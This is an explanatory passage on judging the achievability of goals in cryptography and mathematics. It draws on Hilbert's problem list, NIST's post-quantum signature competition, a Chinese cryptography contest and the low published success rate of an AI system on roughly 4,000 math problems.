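These cases can still refute general rules, because one counterexample is enough. Obfuscation shows that a goal can be possible even if attackers keep breaking attempts to reach it, and HAWK shows that a scheme can be unsound even after surviving years of expert review.

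Lists of problems drawn up before their outcomes are known are less vulnerable to hindsight. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published such a list, of 23 open problems. The tenth was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Mathematicians have solved many of the others.

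Cryptographic competitions also start with a fixed list. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* lists the fourteen signature schemes that entered the second round. NIST dropped five and HAWK's designers withdrew theirs, which left eight. (NIST can drop a scheme that nobody has broken, for instance because it is too slow.) Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026) counted 104 public findings in the first three days of a similar Chinese competition. Some were only bugs in the code, but researchers broke five of the designs outright on the second day. Early failures like these are normal and are little evidence about the designs that remain. However, organisers hold competitions for goals they already consider achievable, so these lists cannot show how often a goal turns out to be impossible.

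The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 seem less sweeping when compared with the number of problems that AI failed to solve. The model behind OpenAI's October results had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), and OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried in cryptography, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.
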